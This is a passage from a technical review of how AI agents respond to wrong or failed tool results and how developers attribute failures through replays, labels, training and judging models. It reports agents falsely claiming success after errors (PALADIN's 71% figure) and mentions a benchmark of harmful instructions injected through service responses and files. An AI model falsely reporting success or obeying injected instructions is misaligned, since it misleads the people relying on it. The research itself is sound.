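No instruction was best for every model. With the code executor, VERIFY cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while COMPARE cut it only to 53.3%. COMPARE worked better for GPT-5.4 mini, with an adoption rate of 23.7% compared with 41.3% under VERIFY. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

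Kraishan, whose agents missed many quiet failures, also tried adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5 points in its reasoning variant, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Detection of quiet failures alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Several differences could explain the contrast:

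- Kraishan measured whether agents treated a result as a problem in what they wrote, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the final answer.
- "Check whether the result is what you expected" doesn't give the agent anything to check against. COMPARE and VERIFY name a standard or an action.
- Kraishan's agents worked through long tasks in simulated accounts and file systems, where they had no prior knowledge of most values. Many of the search and arithmetic questions were ones the models could answer alone.
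- The experiment could have missed a small effect. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +8 points for the reasoning variant, which includes changes as large as those from COMPARE and VERIFY.

Kraishan also draws a contrast with the broken-calculator study by Sun, Min and colleagues, where a short disclaimer did improve detection and the models did not have to carry out a longer plan at the same time.

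### What the agent falls back on

Rejecting a wrong result is useful only if the agent has something better to use instead. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running the same agents with correct search results, with no results, and with paragraphs from the wrong pages. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words of each answer overlap with those of the right answer.

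| What the search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 44.8 | 39.1 | 65.8 |
| No results | 22.3 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Wrong results | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The middle row shows roughly what a perfect filter could achieve if every search result were wrong. Such a filter would recover much of GPT-4o's performance but almost none of Llama's, because Llama could answer very little in this set-up without evidence.

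A prompt warning that the tool might be unreliable brought only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries returned similar ones. It helped Qwen2.5-7B but harmed Llama 3.1 8B. When most results were wrong, the filter rejected nearly all of the wrong ones for Qwen, but the answers improved only slightly. The filter can catch wrong results only if they vary from call to call, so it would accept the inventory tool's cached 45 every time.

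In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's runs failed more often when its first step contained more hedging. The agent could express uncertainty and still follow the misleading evidence, so more doubtful language isn't a sign that a prompt has worked.

The stock agent needs a fallback from outside the model, such as the warehouse system or someone who can look at the shelf.

### Labels on the results

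A tool could also label each result with how much to trust it. Yang and colleagues added such labels to the doctored search results and told the six models to consider the labels when choosing an answer.

| Label on the wrong results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
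| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

Every model adopted fewer wrong values under "Low" than under "High", with an average gap of 4.4 points on matched questions. That effect is far too small, since a label of 0.10 ought to mean that nine results in ten are wrong, and the agents still adopted the value in 71.5% of runs. This may be partly because every result carried the same label and none contained the right answer, so an agent that didn't know the answer had no better candidate. But Guo and colleagues found that small models barely respond to a stated accuracy, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

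The labels had even less effect without an instruction to use them. In that version, no label had a statistically reliable average effect across the six models.

The experiment put labels only on wrong results, so it doesn't show how they affect agents' use of correct ones. If a "Low" label made agents reject correct results just as readily, it would do more harm than good with a mostly reliable tool. The amount of harm depends on how often the label is mistaken, which may depend on who assigns it.

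Yang and colleagues suggest that search providers could label the reliability of their results, using evidence about how reliable their content is. A provider knows where a page came from and when it fetched it, but rarely knows whether a particular claim is true. It also has a commercial reason not to label its own product "Low". The developer who runs the harness has a better incentive to label results accurately, and can track how often checked results are correct for each type of query. But a label based on a tool's average accuracy would be "High" for the cached 45 if the tool is usually right.

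A useful label has to differ between good and bad results from the same tool. A label based on the age of the reading can do this. Under the earlier assumptions about a busy part, a count from a nightly cache has only a 14% chance of still being current eight hours after the refresh, so the harness could label it "Low" without knowing the true count. Since models respond weakly to labels, the harness would do better to fetch a new reading when it can.

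### Training on wrong results

Prompts and labels leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues also trained three open models, using methods that reward different things:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards a model for reproducing example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results. A second, called recovery, added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a wrong result.
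- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model two responses to the same wrong result and rewards it for making the one that resists more likely than the one that adopts. The training used 327 such pairs.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to the same question, here four, and rewards those that are correct. The questions came with both right and wrong search results.

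These methods all act on the answer itself, whereas the calibration training described earlier rewards honest confidence. The table gives the change from the untrained model, in percentage points, first in accuracy when tool results are correct and then in how often the model adopts wrong ones. A good method would keep the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
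|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT (recovery) | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

DPO came closest, but only its effect on Qwen3-30B's adoption was clearly different from zero. SFT made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the example runs came from a Qwen model, so the other two models had to imitate another model's style, which may have contributed to their declines.

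GRPO's reward matches the goal most directly, but its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that GRPO trains the model on differences in reward between answers to the same question. If all four answers repeat the planted value, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. This will happen often when the model usually adopts planted values, especially if it doesn't know the right answer.

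Another method, distillation, trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities for each word. It cut Gemma 4 12B's accuracy with correct tool results from 93.1% to between 59% and 73%, and slightly raised the model's adoption rate. All these training runs used only a few hundred questions or examples, so a developer with far more data might do better.

### Training on errors that announce themselves

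Studies of loud failures report much larger gains. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 example runs, 80% of which contained a fault. GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps, such as correcting an argument, waiting before a retry or ending with an honest explanation. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery listed for it.

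Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's results table). The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success fell from 71% to 17%. The agent needed about 3.2 steps per task, up from 2.1.

The look-up accounts for much of this gain. Without it, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures. A comparison agent without the training, which had a second model check each call and could choose from prepared recovery actions, recovered from 76.3%. For known errors, a good list of remedies may help more than the training. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the runs, so the scores partly reflect how closely an agent's recoveries match those GPT-5 grades highly.

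Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing reinforcement-learning recipe, but added typing errors in the user's request, misleading tool descriptions and duplicate tool names to the training tasks. They did not alter the tool results during training. In the test, the first tool call failed with a visible error, such as a timeout. The last column below is calculated from their published accuracy drops.

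| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy after a loud failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Supervised training on clean tasks | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training on clean tasks made the model worse at handling errors, and drastically worse when the training was supervised. Training on disturbed tasks more than reversed the loss from reinforcement learning on clean tasks, and it didn't reduce accuracy when there were no faults.

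Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. The model gave up without a second call in about 240 runs, compared with 380 for the version trained on clean tasks, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Persistence raises scores on this benchmark because every error disappears after the first call.

Neither study measured whether the training also makes agents less likely to accept plausible wrong values, and there is little reason to expect it to. The look-up in *PALADIN* compares error messages, and a wrong stock count of 45 doesn't contain one. Its simulator could produce silent failures, but the listed examples are mostly server errors, refused logins and malformed data. Persistence doesn't help either, because an agent that accepts the 45 has no reason to call the tool again. Training to switch tools could still be useful if something else alerts the agent to the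 error.

Training on loud failures might even teach a model that results without an error message are safe. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on loud failures and another on the same tasks without faults, then compare how often each adopts faulty results that come without an error message.

### Reading and changing internal signals

Agents sometimes write down the right value in their reasoning and then report the wrong one, so a model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answer. Researchers can look for such information with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) by a learned weight and adds up the products. The probe classifies the tool result as wrong if the total is high and correct if it is low.

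Yang and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the code executor's first output was wrong, using activations recorded just after that output. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept the output. The probes' AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a wrong output scores higher than one with a correct output, so 0.5 is chance.

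The probe could have learned to recognize traces of how the wrong outputs were made, even if the models never registered a conflict with the right answer. Its results therefore don't show that the models detected the errors and accepted them anyway. The wrong outputs all came from one procedure, which multiplied every printed number by a planted factor and often reversed its sign. A negative logarithm where the answer should be positive is easy to spot, and multiplication may also leave unusual strings of digits.

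To test whether the probe detects errors or only traces of the procedure that produced them, researchers could show the model the same outputs without the arithmetic problem. No output would then be right or wrong, so a probe that still separated the two groups would be detecting traces of the procedure. They could also apply the probe, without retraining, to errors produced in a different way, such as by swapping two digits in the correct answer to a sum.

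Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. The researchers averaged the difference between activations with wrong and correct outputs, which gives a direction u, and added a multiple of it to each activation h as the model wrote:

h′ = h + α × g × u

Here u has length 1, g is the average gap between the two groups along u, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the model's activations shift by the full gap towards its activations after a wrong output. The table gives results on 100 new problems.

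| Model | α | Accuracy, correct outputs | Adoption, wrong outputs | Accuracy, wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
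| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |

Only Qwen3-30B at low strength clearly improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, and avoiding 13 adoptions led to only six more right answers. At full strength, it adopted almost nothing because it could answer very few questions. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell partly because more of its runs ended without a usable answer (41%, up from 23%).

Reversing the direction gives mixed evidence about what it represents. In Qwen3-30B, a small reverse push raised adoption from 58% to 86%, as expected if the direction were related to doubt. In Gemma 4 31B, a reverse push at α = −0.5 raised accuracy when outputs were wrong from 17% to 36% and left adoption about the same, which doesn't fit that reading.

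The set-up also made it hard for a model to check a doubtful result. The executor distorted every new calculation by the same factor, and each turn was limited to 300 tokens, which leaves little room to work out a difficult logarithm by hand. Steering might work better with a higher token limit or a second tool.

Even a probe that detects errors the model recognises would miss the stale stock count of 45, because the same text produces the same activations whether or not the count is current.

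## Finding out whether the tool or the model caused a failure

To prevent an agent's failure from recurring, a developer first has to find its cause. The log of a failed run often contains several faults, some of which made no difference to the outcome. The root cause is the first fault whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if the fault had been corrected, which the log does not record.

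Suppose the inventory tool returns the cached count of 45 with yesterday's date on it, but the shelf holds 12. An earlier message in the conversation mentions that 33 parts shipped overnight. The agent overlooks both clues and orders nothing, so the part runs out. The tool returned a stale result, but the agent had enough information to notice.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened in the same run. They think a claim about the cause should be based on replaying the run with only the suspected fault changed.

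### Replaying a failed run

A developer can do this in six steps:

1. Preserve the full record, including the messages, tool results, settings, logs and state of the environment.
2. Find the first divergence, which is the earliest point where the run departs from a correct one.
3. Verify the tool result independently, using a source that shows what was true at the time of the call.
4. Replay the run from that point with the tool result repaired.
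5. Replay it with the original tool result but with the agent's reasoning repaired.
6. Repeat each replay many times, along with an unchanged one, because agents vary from run to run.

The agent's own messages often don't contain enough information to tell whether the tool or the model caused a failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, describes an agent that had to email a friend of the user, wait for a reply and reschedule an event if necessary. No reply came. A model judging the failure saw that the wait had taken about three seconds and blamed the agent for giving up too soon. It then read a settings file and the console log, and found that the agent had waited 180 seconds of simulated time and the environment had delivered nothing, so it changed its verdict from a model fault to an environment fault.

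The record also has to include any randomness in the tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. They differed because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. A developer should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with another copy.

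Some runs can't be replayed exactly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the recorded commands of 94 coding runs and compared every output with the original. Only 70 runs (74%) matched throughout. The others differed mostly because they printed values that change each time. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the question of which reconstructed states are fit for analysis from the question of whether an attribution is accurate.

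The second and third steps often settle simple cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure in which a group of agents had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the group answered five at step 19, when the correct answer was six. The retrieved table listed the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and counted the film below it instead. The tool result was correct, so the error came from the second agent's comparison at step 16.

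The warehouse's record of deliveries and shipments would show how many parts were on the shelf when the stock agent called the inventory tool. Calling the tool again would not verify the old result, because the count may have changed since. The developer should also check that the agent asked about the right part.

### Repairing one thing at a time

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) provides software for the replays. It can replace a tool result or an action at one step, then have the agent redo all its later decisions. Starting from the suspected step is better than rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that full reruns are costly, and that they are hard to interpret because a run may later diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

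A repair to the tool has to cover everything the fault affected. If the cache would return 45 again on a second call, the developer has to correct that result as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that a fault may already have changed the environment. If an agent has placed an order because of a wrong count, correcting the count in the conversation leaves the order in place, and the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. In that case, the replay should start before the order and use a copy of the inventory and ordering systems, so that the agent doesn't buy real parts dozens of times.

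Repairing the reasoning is harder to define, because there is no single correct thought to insert. The repair may use only information that the agent had or could have obtained. Inserting "the shelf holds 12" would correct the tool's error rather than the agent's reasoning. A fair repair would be "this count is from yesterday, so check the warehouse system", followed by a call to that system.

Canale and Soulis (2026, *ReplayRCA*) enforce a similar limit in a benchmark of failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run and may replace one action, after which the original agent continues alone. They delete or shorten the free-text parts of the replacement so that the model can't use them to advise the agent.

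Canale and Soulis also restarted failed runs from a random step and repeated the agent's own action there. Without any repair, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a developer who makes one change and sees one success could easily be wrong about the cause. To account for this, they subtract the success rate of unchanged replays from that of repaired ones.

### A case with shared blame

Suppose the developer replays the stock agent's run many times in each of four versions. The agent succeeds in 20% of replays with nothing changed, 70% with only the tool result repaired, 60% with only the reasoning repaired, and 90% with both repaired.

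How much each repair seems to contribute depends on which one comes first:

| Order of repair | Gain from repairing the tool | Gain from repairing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 70 − 20 = 50 points | 90 − 70 = 20 points |
| Reasoning first | 90 − 60 = 30 points | 60 − 20 = 40 points |
| Average | 40 points | 30 points |

Averaging over the two orders credits 40 points of the 70-point gain to the tool and 30 to the reasoning. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain among its contributors. The 10% of replays that still fail do so for some other reason.

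The gains from each repair alone add up to 90 points (50 + 40), more than both repairs achieve together, because in some replays either one would have been enough. Shah shows the same problem in a simulated system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The steps' effects, measured one at a time, added up to more than the true total. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the equal split that the system's design implies. Shah tested the method only on simulated systems with known causes.

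The shares can also hide something important, as other possible results for the stock agent show:

| As run | Tool repaired | Reasoning repaired | Both repaired | Tool's share | Reasoning's share | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 70 | 0 | The tool |
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 70 | The agent's reasoning |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 35 | 35 | Either one |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% | 35 | 35 | Both |
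| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | Something else |

The third and fourth rows have the same shares, but the developer should respond to them differently. In the third, the developer can choose the easier repair, while in the fourth, neither repair would help on its own. A report on the failure should therefore give all four success rates as well as the shares.

Because success is probabilistic, the definition of a root cause needs a threshold. If "would have succeeded" means a success rate above 50%, both faults in the original example qualify, since fixing one or the other gives a rate of 70% or 60%. The stale count came first, so it is the root cause. But a developer told only that might not fix the agent's reasoning, even though doing so would raise the success rate by another 20 percentage points after the tool was fixed.

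Small differences take many more replays to detect than large ones. With 20 replays of each version, the 50-point gain from repairing the tool has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points, so the repair clearly helps. The difference between the two shares always equals the difference between the two single-repair success rates, which is 10 points here, with a margin of error of about 29 points at 20 replays. The developer would need about 350 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running that many is seldom worthwhile, since both faults deserve attention either way.

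### Whether the agent should have caught the fault

A simpler rule, which Raj and colleagues gave their judging models, is that if a tool was in fact broken, the failure "stays a non-model fault even if the agent also stumbled". But they also told the judges to look for the first departure from what an "ideal, well-exploring, cue-sensitive agent" would have done. These instructions conflict in the stock example. The count was stale, which makes the failure the tool's fault under the first instruction, but an ideal agent would have noticed yesterday's date, which makes it the model's fault under the second.

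The simpler rule has the advantage of keeping broken tools on the repair list. Blaming the model whenever a better agent could have coped would make tool faults gradually disappear from the statistics as agents improved, even if nobody fixed the tools. The rule also takes little work to apply, because it requires only a check of the tool result and no replays.

The reason to expect more of the agent is that real tools fail, and an agent that overlooks a clearly shown date will make the same mistake when another tool returns old data. In the worked example, the simpler rule would leave out the 30 points due to the agent's reasoning.

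How much a competent agent should have noticed depends on the evidence it had. The replays account for this as long as the reasoning repair uses only information that was available to the agent. If the 45 had come without a date and nobody had mentioned the overnight shipments, repairing how the agent read the result would have left success near 20%, and nearly all of the failure would have been attributed to the tool. The agent could still have made a second check without any clue that something was wrong, but not doing so is a fault only if the check was worth the effort.

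In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead define the decisive error as the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, even if something else went wrong earlier. Their reason is that capable agents often correct early mistakes themselves. The counterfactual definition also excludes such mistakes, since repairing an error that the agent later corrected would not change the outcome. The definitions differ when an early fault and a later one both matter. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read a company policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would rescue the run, but only the first mistake is the root cause.

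The choice of attribution rule should depend on what the attribution is for. Someone who maintains the cache only needs to know that its result was stale. A developer choosing training examples needs to know whether the model had enough evidence to notice that. A record such as "stale result, and the agent overlooked the date" gives both people what they need.

### Categories of fault

Developers classify faults like these in two ways. One is by what happened with the tool result, which may have been wrong, unusable, or correct but ignored by the agent. The other is by which part of the system was responsible. Raj and colleagues distinguish the model, the harness, the environment and the grader, the program that decides whether a run succeeded.

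| What happened | Tool result | Responsible part |
|---|---|---|
| The cache returned 45 with no date | Wrong | Environment |
| The inventory system sent the correct count, but the harness cut it off | Unusable | Harness |
| The tool returned 12, and the agent reported plenty of stock | Ignored | Model |
| The agent ordered the part correctly, but the test expected no order | Correct and used | Grader |
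| The cache returned 45 with yesterday's date, and the agent overlooked the date | Wrong, with its date ignored | Environment or model |

The last row is the case with shared blame, and a scheme that allows only one label per failure can't describe it.

Blame is also hard to assign when a tool returns a result the model can't use. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes image tools that mark an object by returning a compressed code for its pixels. The code may be exact, but the model can't tell from this text which object the tool found, so the harness draws the marked area on the image instead. Without that step, developers might disagree about whether to blame the harness for passing on the raw code, the tool for returning it, or the model for failing to interpret it.

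Other schemes sort failures by where they appear in the run. Bi and colleagues divide them into reasoning, control flow and action failures. The action group includes "execution failure", which covers any error while a tool or program is running, so a server outage and a crash caused by the agent's own code would get the same label.

TRAIL, a benchmark of errors in agent runs, has categories for timeouts, missing resources and agents that misinterpret a tool's output, but none for a tool that returns a plausible wrong value. Someone using it to label the undated 45 would have to leave the fault out or put it in a category that doesn't fit, and calling it a misinterpretation would wrongly attribute it to the model. Statistics based on these categories will therefore include few quiet failures, even if they are common.

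*ToolRobustBench* classifies failures by the stage of a single tool call: choosing the tool, understanding its interface, filling in the arguments, and handling what comes back. A fixed program compares each stage with the correct version and traces a visible error to the earliest stage that could explain it. For example, the model may have filled in a wrong argument because it had already chosen the wrong tool.

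Failures often began at an earlier stage than the one where the error appeared. When the researchers simulated faults in running a tool, such as timeouts, the program traced 63.8% of failures to an earlier stage. The share was 35.2% when they altered tool names and descriptions, and 0.3% when they altered the tool's output.

The researchers also asked whether correcting the blamed stage would have rescued the task, and found that it would have in 71 of 98 failures. These were all 48 with only one error, which is almost true by definition, and 23 of the 28 in which one error had led to others. Correcting that stage would not have rescued any of the 22 with several independent faults, which correspond to the row in the earlier table where both repairs are necessary.

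Two small experiments with GPT-5.4 mini tested the labels more directly. In tasks with altered tool names, failures had been labeled as errors in choosing a tool. Showing readable names next to the altered ones raised success from 21 to 30 of 30 tasks. In tasks with confusingly worded requests, many apparent argument errors had begun when the model chose the wrong tool. Extra instructions about arguments left success at 21 of 30, as expected from the labels.

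### How well models find the cause

Replays are expensive, so researchers have tried asking a model to read the log and name the faulty step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, and the judging model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) says the original study reported step accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% on its two subsets. Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of the longer ones.

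TRAIL and another benchmark, AgentRx, extended this work to single agents. Raj and colleagues then built MegaRCA-Mix from much longer records of 50 failures, and people labelled the root cause of each failure. The records include settings, system logs and the grader's output as well as the agent's messages.

They suspected that judges settle on a plausible cause before reading enough. Their method, Continual Search, prompts the judge three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not examined. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8. Each benchmark is scored differently, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

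| Benchmark | Median length in tokens | First answer | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (shorter runs) | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.543 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.608 |

The MegaRCA-Mix score is F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that were correct with the share of true labels it found. Asking Opus 4.8 to reconsider raised F1 only to 0.479. The share of important files the judge had opened rose from 70.5% to 98.5% with Continual Search, and to 75.6% without it. For GPT-5.5, however, both methods raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569. On the short runs there was little left to read, and the extra prompting seems to have led judges to abandon correct answers.

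Judges can be especially bad at recognising when the model was not at fault. In its first answers on MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the failures caused by defects in the benchmark, such as outdated data or a grader that contradicted the instructions. One further round of searching raised this to 50%, with no false alarms.

A judge can also score high on some benchmarks without understanding the failure. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested. In their own set of customer-service runs, most agents had given up, and by convention the label for such a run goes near the end. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that a replay could confirm, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports another shortcut. In one part of a benchmark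 with planted errors, the runs contained no written reasoning after the error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

Shen and colleagues used replays to check whether judging models could identify the decisive step in a failed run. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and estimated its chance of success at each point. They defined the decisive step as the one where this chance fell most. Only seven of 188 answers from four judging models named that step. They also directly tested 95 of the steps the judges had labelled, and at 64 of them the chance of success did not fall at all. Two of the judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

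Restarting the agent at the point where its measured chance of success had collapsed raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at the point a judge had labelled didn't help. These results come from coding tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A mistake that the agent usually makes can leave its measured chance of success unchanged, because the method compares each step with the agent's own average behaviour.

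Models do better at proposing a repair than at matching a label. In the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points over unchanged replays, although the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the 62 failures remained unrepaired after every model's attempts, and some of those may have needed more than one correction. For now, a model's diagnosis is best used to choose which faults to test in a replay.

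### Errors that made no difference

A run with an error message in its log might have failed even without that error. Anthropic tested this on a large scale in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). It ran the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The strictest setting stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory.

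| Resources | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Errors fell by 5.3 points overall and success rose by 6, but most of the gain did not come from preventing crashes. The first increase in resources (the middle row) removed most of the errors but had no clear effect on success, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the limit completely, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages. Scarce resources can therefore cause a failure without leaving an error in the log.

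On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. When memory was tightly limited, they ran out of it before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics with the standard library and needed much less memory. Either more memory or an approach that used less of it would have prevented the crash, so the "out of memory" message in the log is not enough to blame the environment or the model alone.

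Counting how often a suspected fault appears in failed runs has a similar weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reached agents through service responses or local files. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so their large share of the successes doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between the two routes.
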